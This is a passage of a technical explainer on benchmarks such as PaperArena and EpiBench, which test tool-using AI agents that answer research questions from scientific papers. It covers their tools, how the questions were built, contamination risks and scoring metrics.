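# Benchmarks for AI agents that answer research questions from scientific papers with tools

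## What does a benchmark of this kind ask an agent to do?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that people can compare AI systems on the same work. Some recent benchmarks test whether AI systems can answer research questions from scientific papers. The system gets a question, a set of software tools and often a paper as a PDF file, and it has to return an answer that someone can check. *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 784 such questions about artificial intelligence papers. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 102 episodes, which are chains of linked questions where the later ones need evidence found earlier. In both benchmarks, the system often has to combine evidence from several places. For example, one number might be in a chart and another in a table in a different paper.

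These benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it gives an answer. A tool call is one request to an outside program, such as a PDF parser, a search engine or a Python interpreter. A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness (or sometimes the scaffold), has to run the tools and add their output to the model's input. The harness also gives the model its list of tools, keeps the history and sets limits, such as a maximum number of steps.

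Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together. The same model could therefore score differently with a different harness. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, lists scaffolding design among the extra methodological problems in agent testing, and its best-practice document leaves those problems to more specialised guides.

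### The loop

Most of these agents follow a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. At each step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t$, the record of everything it has done and seen so far. An ordinary tool-using agent picks its next action from a set $A$ of possible tool calls. ReAct enlarges that set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language, so the next action may also be free text, which the paper calls a thought. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return a result. It is only added to the context, where it can shape the next tool call. It may be a plan, a note on what the last result contained, or a decision to try another search. For question answering, the agent repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation until it gives a final answer.

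ReAct originally had three simple tools. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, another found the next sentence containing a given string (like Ctrl+F in a browser), and the third ended the task with an answer. With PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, ReAct did better than reasoning without tools at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%), but slightly worse on questions that needed two or more Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%).

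Yao and colleagues then read 200 of the transcripts from the second task to see why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. But the tool-using agent made more reasoning errors (47% of its failures against 16%), including getting stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. So on this task, tools mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The model is old, but the results show why evaluating an agent requires checking its tool calls as well as its final answer.

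PaperArena runs its single agents in a ReAct-style loop. EpiBench implements its loop with function calling, in which the model outputs a structured request naming a tool and its inputs.

### A worked example

The following case is invented. Paper A presents a new method and shows its accuracy, 62, as a bar in a chart. It compares the method with an older one from paper B, which it cites, and paper B lists the older method's accuracy, 58, in a table. The agent receives paper A and this question: by what percentage does the new method improve on the accuracy originally published for the older one? The calls it needs are:

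1. Parse paper A, which turns the PDF into text with separate figures and tables.
2. Read the bar chart in paper A, which gives 62.
3. Resolve the citation, which identifies paper B.
4. Parse paper B.
5. Read the results table in paper B, which gives 58.
6. Compute $(62 - 58)/58 = 0.069$.

The answer is 6.9%. None of the six steps is hard for a person who reads papers for a living, but the agent has to plan them itself because the question doesn't specify a figure, table or formula. The parser has to run before the chart reader because it supplies the figure, but the agent could just as well resolve the citation before reading the chart.

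Small mistakes also change the final answer. If the agent reads the bar as 61, the answer becomes 5.2%, and if it reads 63, the answer becomes 8.6%. Dividing by 62 instead of 58 gives 6.5%. An agent can also read both papers correctly but answer a different question by reporting the difference of 4 points instead of the relative difference.

Tool orchestration means choosing the tools, putting them in order and giving them correct inputs. For each PaperArena question, human experts recorded a minimal tool chain, the shortest sequence of calls they judged enough to answer it. Here, that would be the six calls above. An agent can use a different sequence and still answer correctly, for example by finding a sentence in paper B that gives the value 58.

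EpiBench would make the same problem harder at the start because its task descriptions don't name a target paper. The agent would have to find paper A from indirect hints before it could parse anything.

### The eight tools in PaperArena

Wang and colleagues give every PaperArena agent the same eight tools. (They call the citation searcher a "cross-ref searcher" and the passage retriever a "context retriever".)

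| Tool | What the agent supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| PDF parser | The location of a PDF file | The paper as structured text, with its layout blocks, including tables and figures |
| Figure analyzer | A figure's identifier and a question about it | Text or numbers from the figure |
| Table analyzer | A table's identifier and a question about it | Specific entries or a trend from the table |
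| Citation searcher | A citation as it appears in the paper | The cited work's title, abstract and web address |
| Web searcher | A search query and a number of results | Short extracts with their web addresses |
| Passage retriever | A query and a number of passages | The passages of a long text closest in meaning to the query |
| Database querier | A conference and a paper status, such as "poster" | A list of matching papers |
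| Code executor | A piece of Python code and a time limit | The code's output and any error messages |

The citation searcher returns a description of the cited paper, not its contents, so the worked example needs a second round of parsing. The database holds titles, abstracts and links from major AI conferences, so an agent can use it to help count the papers a conference accepted on some topic, but not to look up numbers inside those papers.

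The figure analyzer also works differently depending on the agent's model. If the model can process images, the tool passes it the figure and caption. If the model handles only text, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first adds a description of the figure to the caption. A text-only agent's score on chart questions therefore depends partly on how well GPT-4o described the chart.

EpiBench gives an agent four tools: web search, a PDF extractor, a search within the extracted text, and an extractor for single figures or tables. The last tool returns the figure itself with its caption, and the model has to read the values from it. Dong and colleagues list no code executor, so the agent has to do its arithmetic in its own text.

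### How the task grew

Early benchmarks of this kind provided no tools and only one paper per question. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers about language processing. People in the field wrote the questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract, and a separate group answered them from the full text. The questions were realistic because the writers did not know the answers. This method also meant that the evidence could be anywhere in the paper, and more than half of the answers based only on text drew on several paragraphs. Only about one question in eight needed a table or figure.

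Figures became a main focus in 2024. For *SPIQA*, Pramanick, Chellappa and Venugopalan (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate about 270,000 questions on the figures and tables of 25,859 computer science papers, and filtered the main test set by hand. In one of their three set-ups, the model receives all of a paper's figures and tables and must pick out the useful ones before it answers. Agents now make this kind of choice through tool calls.

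Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built CharXiv to test chart reading alone. It has 2,323 real charts from papers in eight subjects, with questions that can be answered without the caption or surrounding text. Descriptive questions ask for details such as an axis label, while reasoning questions require comparing or estimating values. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 test, answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions correctly but only 47.1% of the reasoning questions, on which people scored 80.5%. The gap suggests that locating information in a chart and drawing conclusions from it are separate skills. The bar chart in the worked example requires much more locating than reasoning.

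*M3SciQA* (Li, Shangguan and colleagues, 2024) extended the task to several papers. Its 1,452 questions cover 70 clusters, each made of one main paper and the papers it cites. One question asks about the data behind the base model of whichever language model has the most negative correlation on a particular measure. The agent must use a figure in the main paper to identify the language model as DialoGPT, then open the cited DialoGPT paper, the only one that describes the data.

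The models in that study still had no tools. They ranked the cited papers by relevance to the figure and question, and then a language model read the top three papers in GPT-4o's ranking. The best model answered 33.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.5% for human experts, but the experts had an advantage because they already had the correct paper. The second half of each question could also be answered from text alone, so a model never had to combine charts from different papers.

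*NeuSym-RAG* (2025) turned 452 of the M3SciQA questions into an agent task with little change. It gave its agents only the main paper's title, and they had to find the cited paper's title in the reference list themselves.

PaperArena combined these strands and added tools for search, calculation and database queries. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work as mostly tool-free and limited to single papers. That is fair for QASPER, SPIQA and CharXiv, but less fair to M3SciQA, which already combined figures with several papers and is missing from their comparison of benchmarks. PaperArena clearly goes beyond M3SciQA by letting the agent decide how to work through the material. Dong and colleagues object that PaperArena questions rarely require combining several figures and tables, and they designed EpiBench to require it.

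Other groups have since built broader benchmarks. *PaperMind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on papers from seven fields, including medicine, physics and economics. In one of its four task types, the agent receives a single PDF and has to find evidence on its own in cited works or online. *PaperScope* contains questions that span sets of related papers, chosen from a pool of more than 2,000 on AI.

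### Four abilities

Wang and colleagues sort the PaperArena questions by the main ability each one requires:

- **Multi-step reasoning** (170 questions) covers theoretical problems that need a chain of deductions, such as deriving the formula that maximises some objective in a paper's theorem.
- **Multimodal understanding** (261 questions) means reading charts and other images together with the text, for instance to measure the gap between two bars.
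- **Cross-paper integration** (194 questions) means combining information from more than one paper. One of the published samples has the same shape as the worked example above: a percentage improvement over a baseline in a cited paper.
- **Database querying** (159 questions) covers questions about large collections of papers, such as how fast a topic grew at a conference.

The four counts add up to 784, so every question has exactly one label, even though a question can require more than one skill. The 62-against-58 problem would count as cross-paper integration, but an agent could fail it by misreading the bar chart, which would lower its cross-paper score.

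## How are questions that need several papers and tools written?

For both PaperArena and EpiBench, language models drafted the questions and computer scientists with PhD-level training corrected them. Writing a cross-paper question by hand is slow because the writer has to read at least two papers closely, find two pieces of evidence that fit together, and check that there is no easier way to reach the answer. A model produces drafts quickly, but many are poor, so the quality of the finished questions depends mostly on how well people corrected them.

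### How PaperArena chose its papers

Wang and colleagues started with 14,435 openly available AI papers published in 2025. From these they chose 50 typical papers and 50 outlying ones, because the papers cluster heavily around a few popular topics and a random sample would have repeated those topics.

That required a measure of how much two papers differ. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each paper with 20 yes-or-no features covering its influence, research field, kind of method and kind of evaluation. The distance $d$ between two papers is the number of features on which they differ, so papers that match on 17 features have a distance of 3.

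A method called K-Medoids picked the typical papers. It looks for the 50 papers that best stand in for the whole collection. Each of the 14,435 papers counts its distance to the nearest of the 50, and the method tries to make the sum of these distances as small as possible:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_{50}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{14435} \; \min_{k} \, d(v_i, v_{c_k})$$

Here $v_i$ is the feature list of paper $i$, and $c_1$ to $c_{50}$ are the chosen papers. Choosing them is like placing 50 fire stations in a region to minimize the total distance from all the houses, which puts most of the stations where the houses are.

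Farthest-point sampling picked the other 50 papers. At each step, it adds the paper whose nearest already chosen neighbour is farthest away. In the fire-station analogy, each new station goes to the house farthest from any existing station, however isolated that house is.

Half of the sample therefore comes from the edges of the collection. This makes the benchmark more varied, but it also means an average score on PaperArena doesn't estimate how well an agent would do on a typical AI paper from 2025. The 20 features also leave out properties that probably matter more here than the research field, such as how many charts a paper contains and how much it relies on numbers from the papers it cites.

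### From a draft to a finished question

The drafting prompt gives a model one paper and asks for ten very hard questions about it. Each question must need a chain of 4 to 10 tool calls, and reading the supplied PDF must not be enough to answer it. The prompt includes four templates:

- Find the score that a table reports for an older method, look up the original score for the same data in the cited paper, and compute the difference. (This is the 62-against-58 problem with a table instead of a bar chart.)
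- Find the value of a constant in the cited paper it came from, and use it to recompute a result in the first paper.
- Compare a diagram of a model's architecture with the official documentation of PyTorch, a programming library, and name the input that the documentation lacks.
- Take a paper's claim to the best performance on some dataset, use the database to find papers from a later conference that test on the same data, and report the difference.

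Three language models wrote 2,875 draft questions, close to the 3,000 there would be if each model wrote ten per paper. PhD experts then filtered, rewrote and labelled the drafts, leaving 784 questions (27%).

The 2025 version of the paper describes the drafting differently. According to that version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the drafts and 1,215 of them went to human verification, but the final number is again 784. The rejection rate is 35% in this version and 73% in the other, so it isn't a good measure of how strict the experts were.

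The 2025 version also describes a program that checked each draft before people did. It ran the draft's proposed tool chain step by step and recorded the intermediate results, which helped expose questions that were invalid or lacked necessary detail. When this process produced a good new chain, Wang and colleagues added it to the pool of examples that guided later drafts.

Under a written guideline, the annotators had to discard any question that the model had based on invented facts, that needed only a keyword lookup, or that couldn't be answered with the eight tools. They then rewrote the rest to sound like something a researcher might ask.

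The most important change at this stage was removing phrases that show where the answer is. For example, a draft might begin "According to Table 3" and then ask for a method's F1-score on some dataset (F1 is an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms). The annotator deletes the opening, which leaves a question like the guideline's sample, "What is the specific F1-score achieved by Method X in the dataset Y?" The answer is the same, but the agent can no longer send "Table 3" straight to the table analyzer. It has to parse the paper and find the table that compares methods on dataset Y before it can read the value. The PaperArena project page lists this step as "question obfuscation".

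Drafts contain so many pointers because an early version of the prompt required the models to give exact names for tables and citations, so that tools could locate them without ambiguity. A pointer also identifies which number the question is about. A paper may report several F1-scores for the same method and dataset, for example one in the main results, another in a test with part of the method switched off, and a third in an appendix that uses different data splits. Without the pointer, the question has to include the relevant condition, or it has more than one defensible answer.

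Finally, the annotators recorded the exact answer, the minimal tool chain, the answer format and the difficulty. For numbers, they also specified a unit and an acceptable margin of error. In the 62-against-58 example, a margin of two percentage points would accept an answer based on a bar misread by one point. A margin of half a point would reject that answer but still accept the result of dividing by the wrong number.

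### What the 784 questions contain

| Difficulty | Multiple choice | Concise answer | Open answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38 | 106 | 23 | 167 |
| Medium | 61 | 185 | 122 | 368 |
| Hard | 27 | 82 | 140 | 249 |
| Total | 126 | 373 | 285 | 784 |

In the guideline, an easy question needs direct retrieval, a medium one needs several linked steps, and a hard one needs complex synthesis, running code or following references to other papers. A concise answer is a name or a number, and an open answer is a short explanatory paragraph.

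Open answers make up 56% of the hard questions but only 14% of the easy ones, so the difference in scores between the two levels partly reflects the difference between writing a paragraph and giving a number. Format doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Within each format, all nine models in the 2025 results scored lower on medium questions than on easy ones, and lower still on hard ones. Difficulty had less effect on the human experts, whose scores on open questions fell only from 87.5% at the easy level to 82.4% at the hard level, and the easy score is based on just eight questions.

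About a quarter of the questions (194 of 784) are labeled as cross-paper integration. An agent that failed all of them but answered the rest correctly would still score 75%, so the overall score mostly measures other work, such as reading charts and querying the database.

Even the figure of 194 is uncertain, because in the 2025 version Wang and colleagues give the same four counts under partly different names. The 194 questions come under "browsing", which means searching the web or databases, and the 159 that later became database questions come under "coding", which means solving numerical problems. These are different skills from combining two papers and querying a database, so the counts are probably best read as a rough guide to what the questions demand. Some questions under other labels may also need a second paper, since the drafting prompt pushed the models towards outside sources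 every time.

### How EpiBench built its episodes

Dong and colleagues began with 68 classic papers from six areas of computer vision and machine learning. They expanded this set with Connected Papers, an online tool that uses citation links to map papers related to a given one. After removing duplicates and applying basic quality filters, they had 485 papers.

Adding papers by following citation links suits questions that span several papers. Papers close together in a citation network often use the same datasets and the same older methods as baselines, so their numbers are more likely to be comparable than those of two papers picked at random from a large AI collection.

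GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, then drafted the episodes. For each question, it also wrote a checklist of tool calls, giving the target paper and, where relevant, the target figure or table. People could use the checklist to verify the intended steps.

As an EpiBench episode, the 62-against-58 problem would become a series of questions. The first might describe the new method indirectly and ask which paper introduced it. The next might ask for its accuracy in the bar chart, and another might ask the agent to find the older method's paper and its original score. A final question would ask about the improvement, and the agent would have to answer from what it had already gathered, because EpiBench switches off the tools for final questions that test the reuse of evidence.

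Five annotators with PhDs in computer science revised the drafts. They removed ambiguous cases, corrected the evidence that each answer should rest on, and checked that the final question really depended on earlier findings. They also made sure that every required paper contributed something essential, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Dong and colleagues report how much of each draft survived:

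| What the annotators did | Share of the 102 episodes |
|---|---|
| Kept the draft as it was | 8% |
| Made light edits | 6% |
| Rewrote the final question | 27% |
| Rewrote all the questions | 33% |
| Rebuilt the episode, including its papers and evidence | 26% |

The last three rows all involve a new final question, so in 86% of the episodes GPT-5.2's draft of the question that combines everything was not good enough to keep. Major revisions occurred in 94% of the hard episodes, which implies roughly three quarters of the easy ones. GPT-5.2 was evidently much better at suggesting material than at writing questions that need all of it.

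The finished benchmark has 39 easy and 63 hard episodes, most of them with four to six questions. Some ask which papers or settings satisfy a list of conditions, some compare results across papers, and others collect evidence from several places. Some episodes give the title of the starting paper, while others give citation clues, such as an author and a venue, or only a partial description.

Dong and colleagues assigned difficulty according to the number of questions, the amount of evidence to combine across papers and images, and how much of that evidence the agent must reuse. However, among the eight models, only the results for xAI's Grok-4.1 match the stated split of 39 easy and 63 hard episodes. The best score on the hard episodes, GPT-5.2's 29.23%, equals 19 out of 65 and doesn't correspond to any whole number of episodes out of 63. The percentages for Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, an open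 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fit 53 easy and 49 hard episodes. The hard scores of different models thus appear to cover somewhat different episodes, so a gap of a few points between two of them means little.

### Answers without the intended work

A model's training data may already contain the answer to a question. PaperArena reduces this risk mainly by using recent papers. All of them date from 2025, and the model versions first tested date from October 2024 to July 2025, so most of the models were unlikely to have been trained on the papers. This protection was incomplete from the start, because AI papers often circulate as preprints months before publication, and it weakens over time. The questions are also public, so a model trained in 2026 could have both the papers and the answers in its training data.

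EpiBench is more exposed to memorization because later papers and web pages often repeat the main results of classic papers. Dong and colleagues rely mainly on the form of the questions to limit this. A model may have memorized the headline accuracy of a famous method, but it is less likely to have memorized how a curve in the fourth figure of the method's paper compares with a table entry in another paper.

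They also checked which sources each agent had opened. For every question, the annotators listed the evidence units (specific figures and tables) that the answer should rest on. GPT-5.2 had opened 86% of the listed units on the questions it answered correctly, compared with 49% for Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking and 29% for GLM-4.5V, another open Chinese model. Dong and colleagues take low values as a sign that a model relied on prior knowledge or guessed. That is plausible, but the two human experts reached only 87%. A person who knows the field or finds the same fact elsewhere must not need all of the listed evidence, so a missing unit doesn't prove that an agent guessed.

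A question can also be easier than its author intended because the answer appears in the abstract. Abstracts usually report a paper's best results, often including the percentage improvement that a question asks the agent to compute. Removing the phrase "According to the abstract" makes the question look harder, but the agent can still find the answer there. PaperArena's drafting prompt rules out questions that the supplied paper alone can answer, and its annotators were told to drop trivial ones. A more direct test would be to give a model only the titles and abstracts, then remove the questions it answers correctly.

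An agent with web search may also find a copy of the benchmark itself, with the answers attached. *Search-Time Data Contamination* examined this on three widely used benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. For about 3% of the questions, search agents found the dataset with its correct answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. Accuracy on these questions dropped after the researchers blocked the site.

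The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes finding answers online during a test from contamination of training data. It notes that this can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so using recent papers doesn't prevent it. PaperArena gives its agents a web searcher, and its questions and answers are available online, so anyone who runs the benchmark today should block the pages that host them and check the search logs for copies. Partial leaks, such as a blog post that discusses a paper's results, are harder to block. A researcher could reasonably use such a post, but it can let the agent answer without reading the chart.

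### Wrong and rival reference answers

PaperArena's annotators discarded ambiguous questions and standardised the answer formats, but 285 questions still call for an open answer. Good answers to these can differ in wording and emphasis, so a model judge has to decide whether they match the reference. EpiBench avoids much of this judging by asking objective questions, many of them multiple choice with more than one correct option. Allowing several correct options also makes guessing harder, because four options with one or more correct give 15 possible answers instead of four.

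Using the web adds another problem because the correct answer can change. A question about "the current documentation" could have one answer when the annotator writes it and another when an agent attempts it a year later, so the sample question about PyTorch specifies version 2.0.

Reference answers can also be wrong. In PaperArena, a program called MinerU converted the PDF to text before a model drafted the answer, and agents also use MinerU to parse PDFs. If MinerU shifts a column in a table, the draft answer and the agent's answer may contain the same mistake. The agent would then be marked correct, while one that read the table correctly would lose the point. Finding the mistake requires a person to check the original PDF.

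Wang and colleagues report that their annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. This statistic compares the disagreement observed between annotators, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if they had labelled at random in the same proportions, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Researchers usually treat values above 0.8 as reliable. For example, two people who assigned difficulty labels at random in PaperArena's proportions would disagree on about 63% of the questions. If the 0.83 applied to PaperArena's difficulty labels, the actual disagreement would be about 11%.

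A value this high suggests that the guideline was clear enough for different experts to apply it similarly, but it doesn't show that they were right. The annotators reviewed the same model-written drafts, and more than one expert may accept the same plausible wrong answer. Agreement also doesn't rule out shortcuts, since two people can overlook the same sentence in an abstract. Wang and colleagues calculated the figure on a subset of unstated size, so its margin of error is unknown.

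Another hint comes from three PhD candidates who later answered 200 of the questions and scored 83.5%. Some of the answers marked wrong were their own mistakes, and others may have been marked wrong because the reference answer was wrong, but the score doesn't show how many of each. An independent group could find out by solving a random sample of the questions without seeing the drafts, then investigating every mismatch with the reference answers.

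### When the drafting model also takes the test

GPT-5.2 drafted EpiBench, served as its model judge, and came first among the eight models in the main results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only drafting model for the 2025 version of PaperArena and also scored highest on it. A model might find its own phrasing easier to interpret, or draft questions that suit the way it searches. It may also make the same mistake in the test as in its draft answer, and get credit for it if no annotator catches the error.

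Dong and colleagues answer that their annotators rewrote so much that little of GPT-5.2's style remains. This is a good argument about phrasing but a weaker one about the choice of papers and evidence, because 74% of the episodes were not rebuilt and may still follow the model's choices. PaperArena also uses three drafting models, which reduces the influence of any one of them.

Neither benchmark shows that such an advantage exists, but even a small one could change the ranking. On the hard episodes of EpiBench, GPT-5.2 solved 19 and Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 17. One could check whether GPT-5.2's lead shrinks on the episodes that the annotators rebuilt completely. But EpiBench has only about 27 of those and eight left as drafted, which is probably too few for a clear answer.

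LABBench2, a biology benchmark, avoids this concern by using questions written by human experts. Sci-MMR instead starts from graphs that map the arguments in scientific papers.

### What is lost by using only computer science

The benchmarks stayed within AI for practical reasons. Most AI papers are free to read, and the researchers who built the benchmarks could check the answers themselves, whereas they would have had much more trouble spotting a wrong answer about a protein assay.

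AI papers also present evidence in an unusually uniform way. A typical one proposes a method, runs it on public datasets and lists its scores beside those of older methods. Two papers often report the same measure on the same dataset, so a question can ask for the difference between their scores. In medicine, two trials of one drug may differ in dose, patients and length of follow-up, and the hard part is deciding whether their results are comparable at all. A benchmark made of AI papers tests some of this judgment when data splits or settings differ, but subtracting one score from another is valid much more often than in medicine.

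The kinds of images also differ between fields. AI papers often use bar charts, line plots and architecture diagrams, while a biologist may need to judge a microscope image and a chemist a spectrum. Important evidence in biology and chemistry can also be in supplementary files or behind a paywall. PaperArena's citation searcher uses a preprint server that covers AI very well but many other subjects poorly, so other fields would need different tools as well as different questions.

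Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore evidence of how well agents read machine learning papers. They could overstate performance in other fields, because models are trained on a great deal of writing about machine learning and the papers follow familiar patterns. They could also understate performance in fields whose questions depend more on text than on charts. Wang and colleagues list other disciplines as future work.

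## How are agents run and scored?

PaperArena and EpiBench both run agents in a ReAct-style loop, but they set different limits and count success differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, run as a single agent, answered 36% of PaperArena's questions correctly. In EpiBench, it correctly answered 62% of the questions before each episode's final one but completed only 15% of episodes, because one wrong answer fails the whole episode.

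| | PaperArena | EpiBench |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of success | One question | A chain of questions, usually four to six |
| Agents per task | One, or a manager with workers | One |
| Tools | Eight | Four, with none on final questions that test reuse |
| Step limit | 40 per question | 10 per question, plus one last chance to answer |
| Model judge | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |

### One agent, or a manager with workers

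Wang and colleagues run each model in two set-ups on a platform called PaperArena-Hub. In the single-agent set-up, one agent plans the work and makes every tool call, so its context fills up with parsed papers, search results and error messages. In the multi-agent set-up, a manager makes the plan and gives parts of it to workers, each with its own context.

For the 62-against-58 problem, the manager might assign one worker to find the new method's accuracy in paper A and another to find the older method's accuracy in paper B. It would then receive two numbers instead of two long documents. This keeps its context short, but the manager doesn't see anything the workers leave out. If the two papers tested on different data splits and neither worker reports it, the manager can't detect the difference.

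An agent may take up to 40 steps per question and write up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at a time. A system prompt instructs it to give its reason before each tool call. When a call fails, the harness returns the error message so the agent can correct its input, but the retry counts towards the 40 steps.

The models run at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to their choice of words, so the same agent can answer the same question differently. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each configuration three times. The published accuracies more likely come from a single run or a vote among the three than from an average, because all but one of the 162 entries (nine models, two set-ups, and nine combinations of format and difficulty) match a whole number of correct answers to within rounding. An average of three runs would often give a fraction. The accuracies have no error bars.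 With 784 questions, a score near 38% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a lead of about a point between two models means little.

PaperArena also measures pass@k, where the agent attempts each question $k$ times and the majority answer counts. Elsewhere, pass@k usually means at least one attempt was correct, which is much easier. An agent that is right 40% of the time has a 78% chance of at least one correct answer in three tries, but only a 35% chance of two or more. Voting can score higher than 35% when the wrong answers differ from each other, but PaperArena's pass@k still isn't comparable with most other benchmarks' pass@k.

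### Ten steps per question and a final question without tools

Dong and colleagues built EpiBench's harness on smolagents, an open-source library for agents. The agent can take up to 10 steps for each question in an episode. If it still has no answer, it gets one more response to summarise what it found and give a final answer.

Dong and colleagues also tried limits of 5 and 15 steps to see whether the default of 10 was enough. Success rose between 5 and 10 but hardly changed between 10 and 15, so the default limit probably reduces success very little. PaperArena's 40-step limit is probably also more than enough, since the average run used between 7 and 13 tool calls.

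In EpiBench, everything the agent retrieves goes into a memory that lasts for the whole episode. The prompt instructs the agent to check this memory before searching again and to rely on retrieved evidence instead of prior knowledge. On final questions that test reuse of this evidence, the harness switches off the tools, so the agent has only the memory to work from. Success rates are much higher when the tools stay on.

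The rule can also hurt an agent that takes a reasonable shortcut. Suppose an early question asks for one value from a chart, and the agent finds that value in the paper's text without extracting the chart. Its answer is correct, but if the final question is about another bar in the same chart, the agent no longer has a way to see it.

### How errors add up over an episode

PaperArena's main score is accuracy, the share of questions that the judge marks correct. EpiBench's main score is the episode success rate. If $y_{i,t}$ is 1 when the agent answers question $t$ of episode $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ episodes

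$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad s_i = \prod_{t} y_{i,t}$$

The product $s_i$ is 1 only if every answer in the episode is correct. An agent that is right 90% of the time on each of four independent questions completes about 66% of its episodes ($0.9^4 = 0.656$). With six questions, this falls to 53%. To complete 90% of four-question episodes, the agent would need to answer 97.4% of the questions correctly.

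An agent's errors aren't fully independent. If it opens the wrong paper at the start, it may get every later question wrong, which concentrates its mistakes in fewer episodes and leaves more episodes without any. GPT-5.2 answered 87.6% of the earlier questions and 59.4% of the final ones correctly. If its errors were independent, it would succeed in about 35% of episodes with four earlier questions ($0.876^4 \times 0.594$). Its actual success rate was 39.6%, which is fairly close.

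Requiring every answer in an episode to be correct makes lucky guesses much less valuable. GLM-4.5V answered 31% of the final questions in hard episodes correctly but completed none of those episodes. However, this requirement also compounds errors in the benchmark. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong, about 10% of five-question episodes would contain at least one wrong reference, and a perfect agent would fail them. Dong and colleagues also report accuracy separately for final and earlier questions, because they deliberately made the final ones harder. A wrong reference affects these scores less, because the agent loses credit for one question instead of a whole episode.

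### Did the agent make the right tool calls?

PaperArena's efficiency measure compares the calls an agent made with the minimal tool chain. If $X_k$ is the chain that the agent executed for question $k$ and $M_k$ is the minimal one, then for $n$ questions

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{|X_k \cap M_k|}{|X_k|}$$

The 62-against-58 problem has a minimal chain of six calls. An agent that makes these six calls, plus two unnecessary web searches and two failed attempts to run code, has an efficiency of 6/10, or 60%.

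The measure also penalises valid alternatives. An agent could find paper B with the web searcher instead of the citation searcher, then use the passage retriever to find a sentence that gives the value 58. It would reach the right answer in six calls, as many as the minimal chain, but its efficiency would be 67% because only four of its calls would match that chain.

An agent that gives up early can get a higher efficiency score. If it parses paper A and then guesses, its only call belongs to the minimal chain, so its efficiency is 100%. Wrong answers count in the average like right ones, so the measure can favour agents that do too little. Among the single agents, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had the second-lowest accuracy but a higher efficiency (36.9%) than OpenAI's o4-mini-high (35.1%), which came third in accuracy.

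The formula also doesn't fully specify what counts as a match. The six-call chain uses the PDF parser twice, so if repeated tools count only once in the overlap, even a perfect run scores 5/6. If only the tool's name has to match, a call that analyses the wrong figure counts as correct. The human experts reached 75% with a somewhat different set of tools, so 100% is not a realistic target.

EpiBench measures tool use in two parts. Its evidence correctness checks whether the agent opened the figures and tables that its correct answers should rest on:

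$$\text{EC} = \frac{\sum_{i,t} y_{i,t}\,|E_{i,t} \cap A_{i,t}|}{\sum_{i,t} y_{i,t}\,|E_{i,t}|}$$

Here $E_{i,t}$ is the set of required evidence units and $A_{i,t}$ is the set the agent accessed. Suppose the first question requires the bar chart in paper A, and the agent opens the chart and answers correctly. The second requires the table in paper B, but the agent gets the correct value from a web page. It answers the final question wrongly, so neither sum includes that question. The agent opened one of the two units required by the questions it answered correctly, so its evidence correctness is 50%.

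This measures access, and an agent that opens a chart may not have read it properly. The score also doesn't penalize opening too much, so an agent that extracted every figure and table from every relevant paper would score 100%.

The minimality gap is supposed to catch that kind of waste. Despite its name, it is a ratio, the number of calls the agent made ($c_i$) divided by the number in the minimal path ($c_i^*$), averaged over successful episodes:

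$$\text{MG} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{c_i}{c_i^*}$$

A minimality gap of 1 means the agent made no extra calls. For example, an agent might solve one episode with 12 calls when 8 were enough (a ratio of 1.5), solve another with the 10 calls it needed (1.0), and fail a third after 40 calls. The failed episode doesn't count, so the agent's minimality gap is 1.25, the average of the other two ratios.

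A weak agent can therefore look efficient if it solves only the episodes that happen to go smoothly. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking had an average gap of 1.01, the same as the human experts, although it completed only 14 of the 102 episodes. Its perfect 1.00 on the hard episodes comes from only two successes. GPT-5.2 looks less efficient, with a gap of 1.30, although it solved nearly three times as many episodes.

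The formula cannot produce one of the published values. GLM-4.5V completed no hard episodes, so calculating its gap for them would require dividing by zero, yet the reported gap is 2.60, the same as for easy episodes.

A better measure of efficiency would divide an agent's total calls by the number of episodes it solved. In the three-episode example, that is 62 calls for two successes, or 31 per solved episode. Another option is to compare two agents only on the episodes that both solved.

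### Item response theory

Accuracy gives every question the same weight. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, instead estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is at the same time. PaperArena uses a version with two parameters per question. The probability that agent $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a_i(\theta_j - \beta_i))}$$

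Here $\theta_j$ is the agent's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. The discrimination $a_i$ controls how quickly the probability changes as ability moves away from that point.

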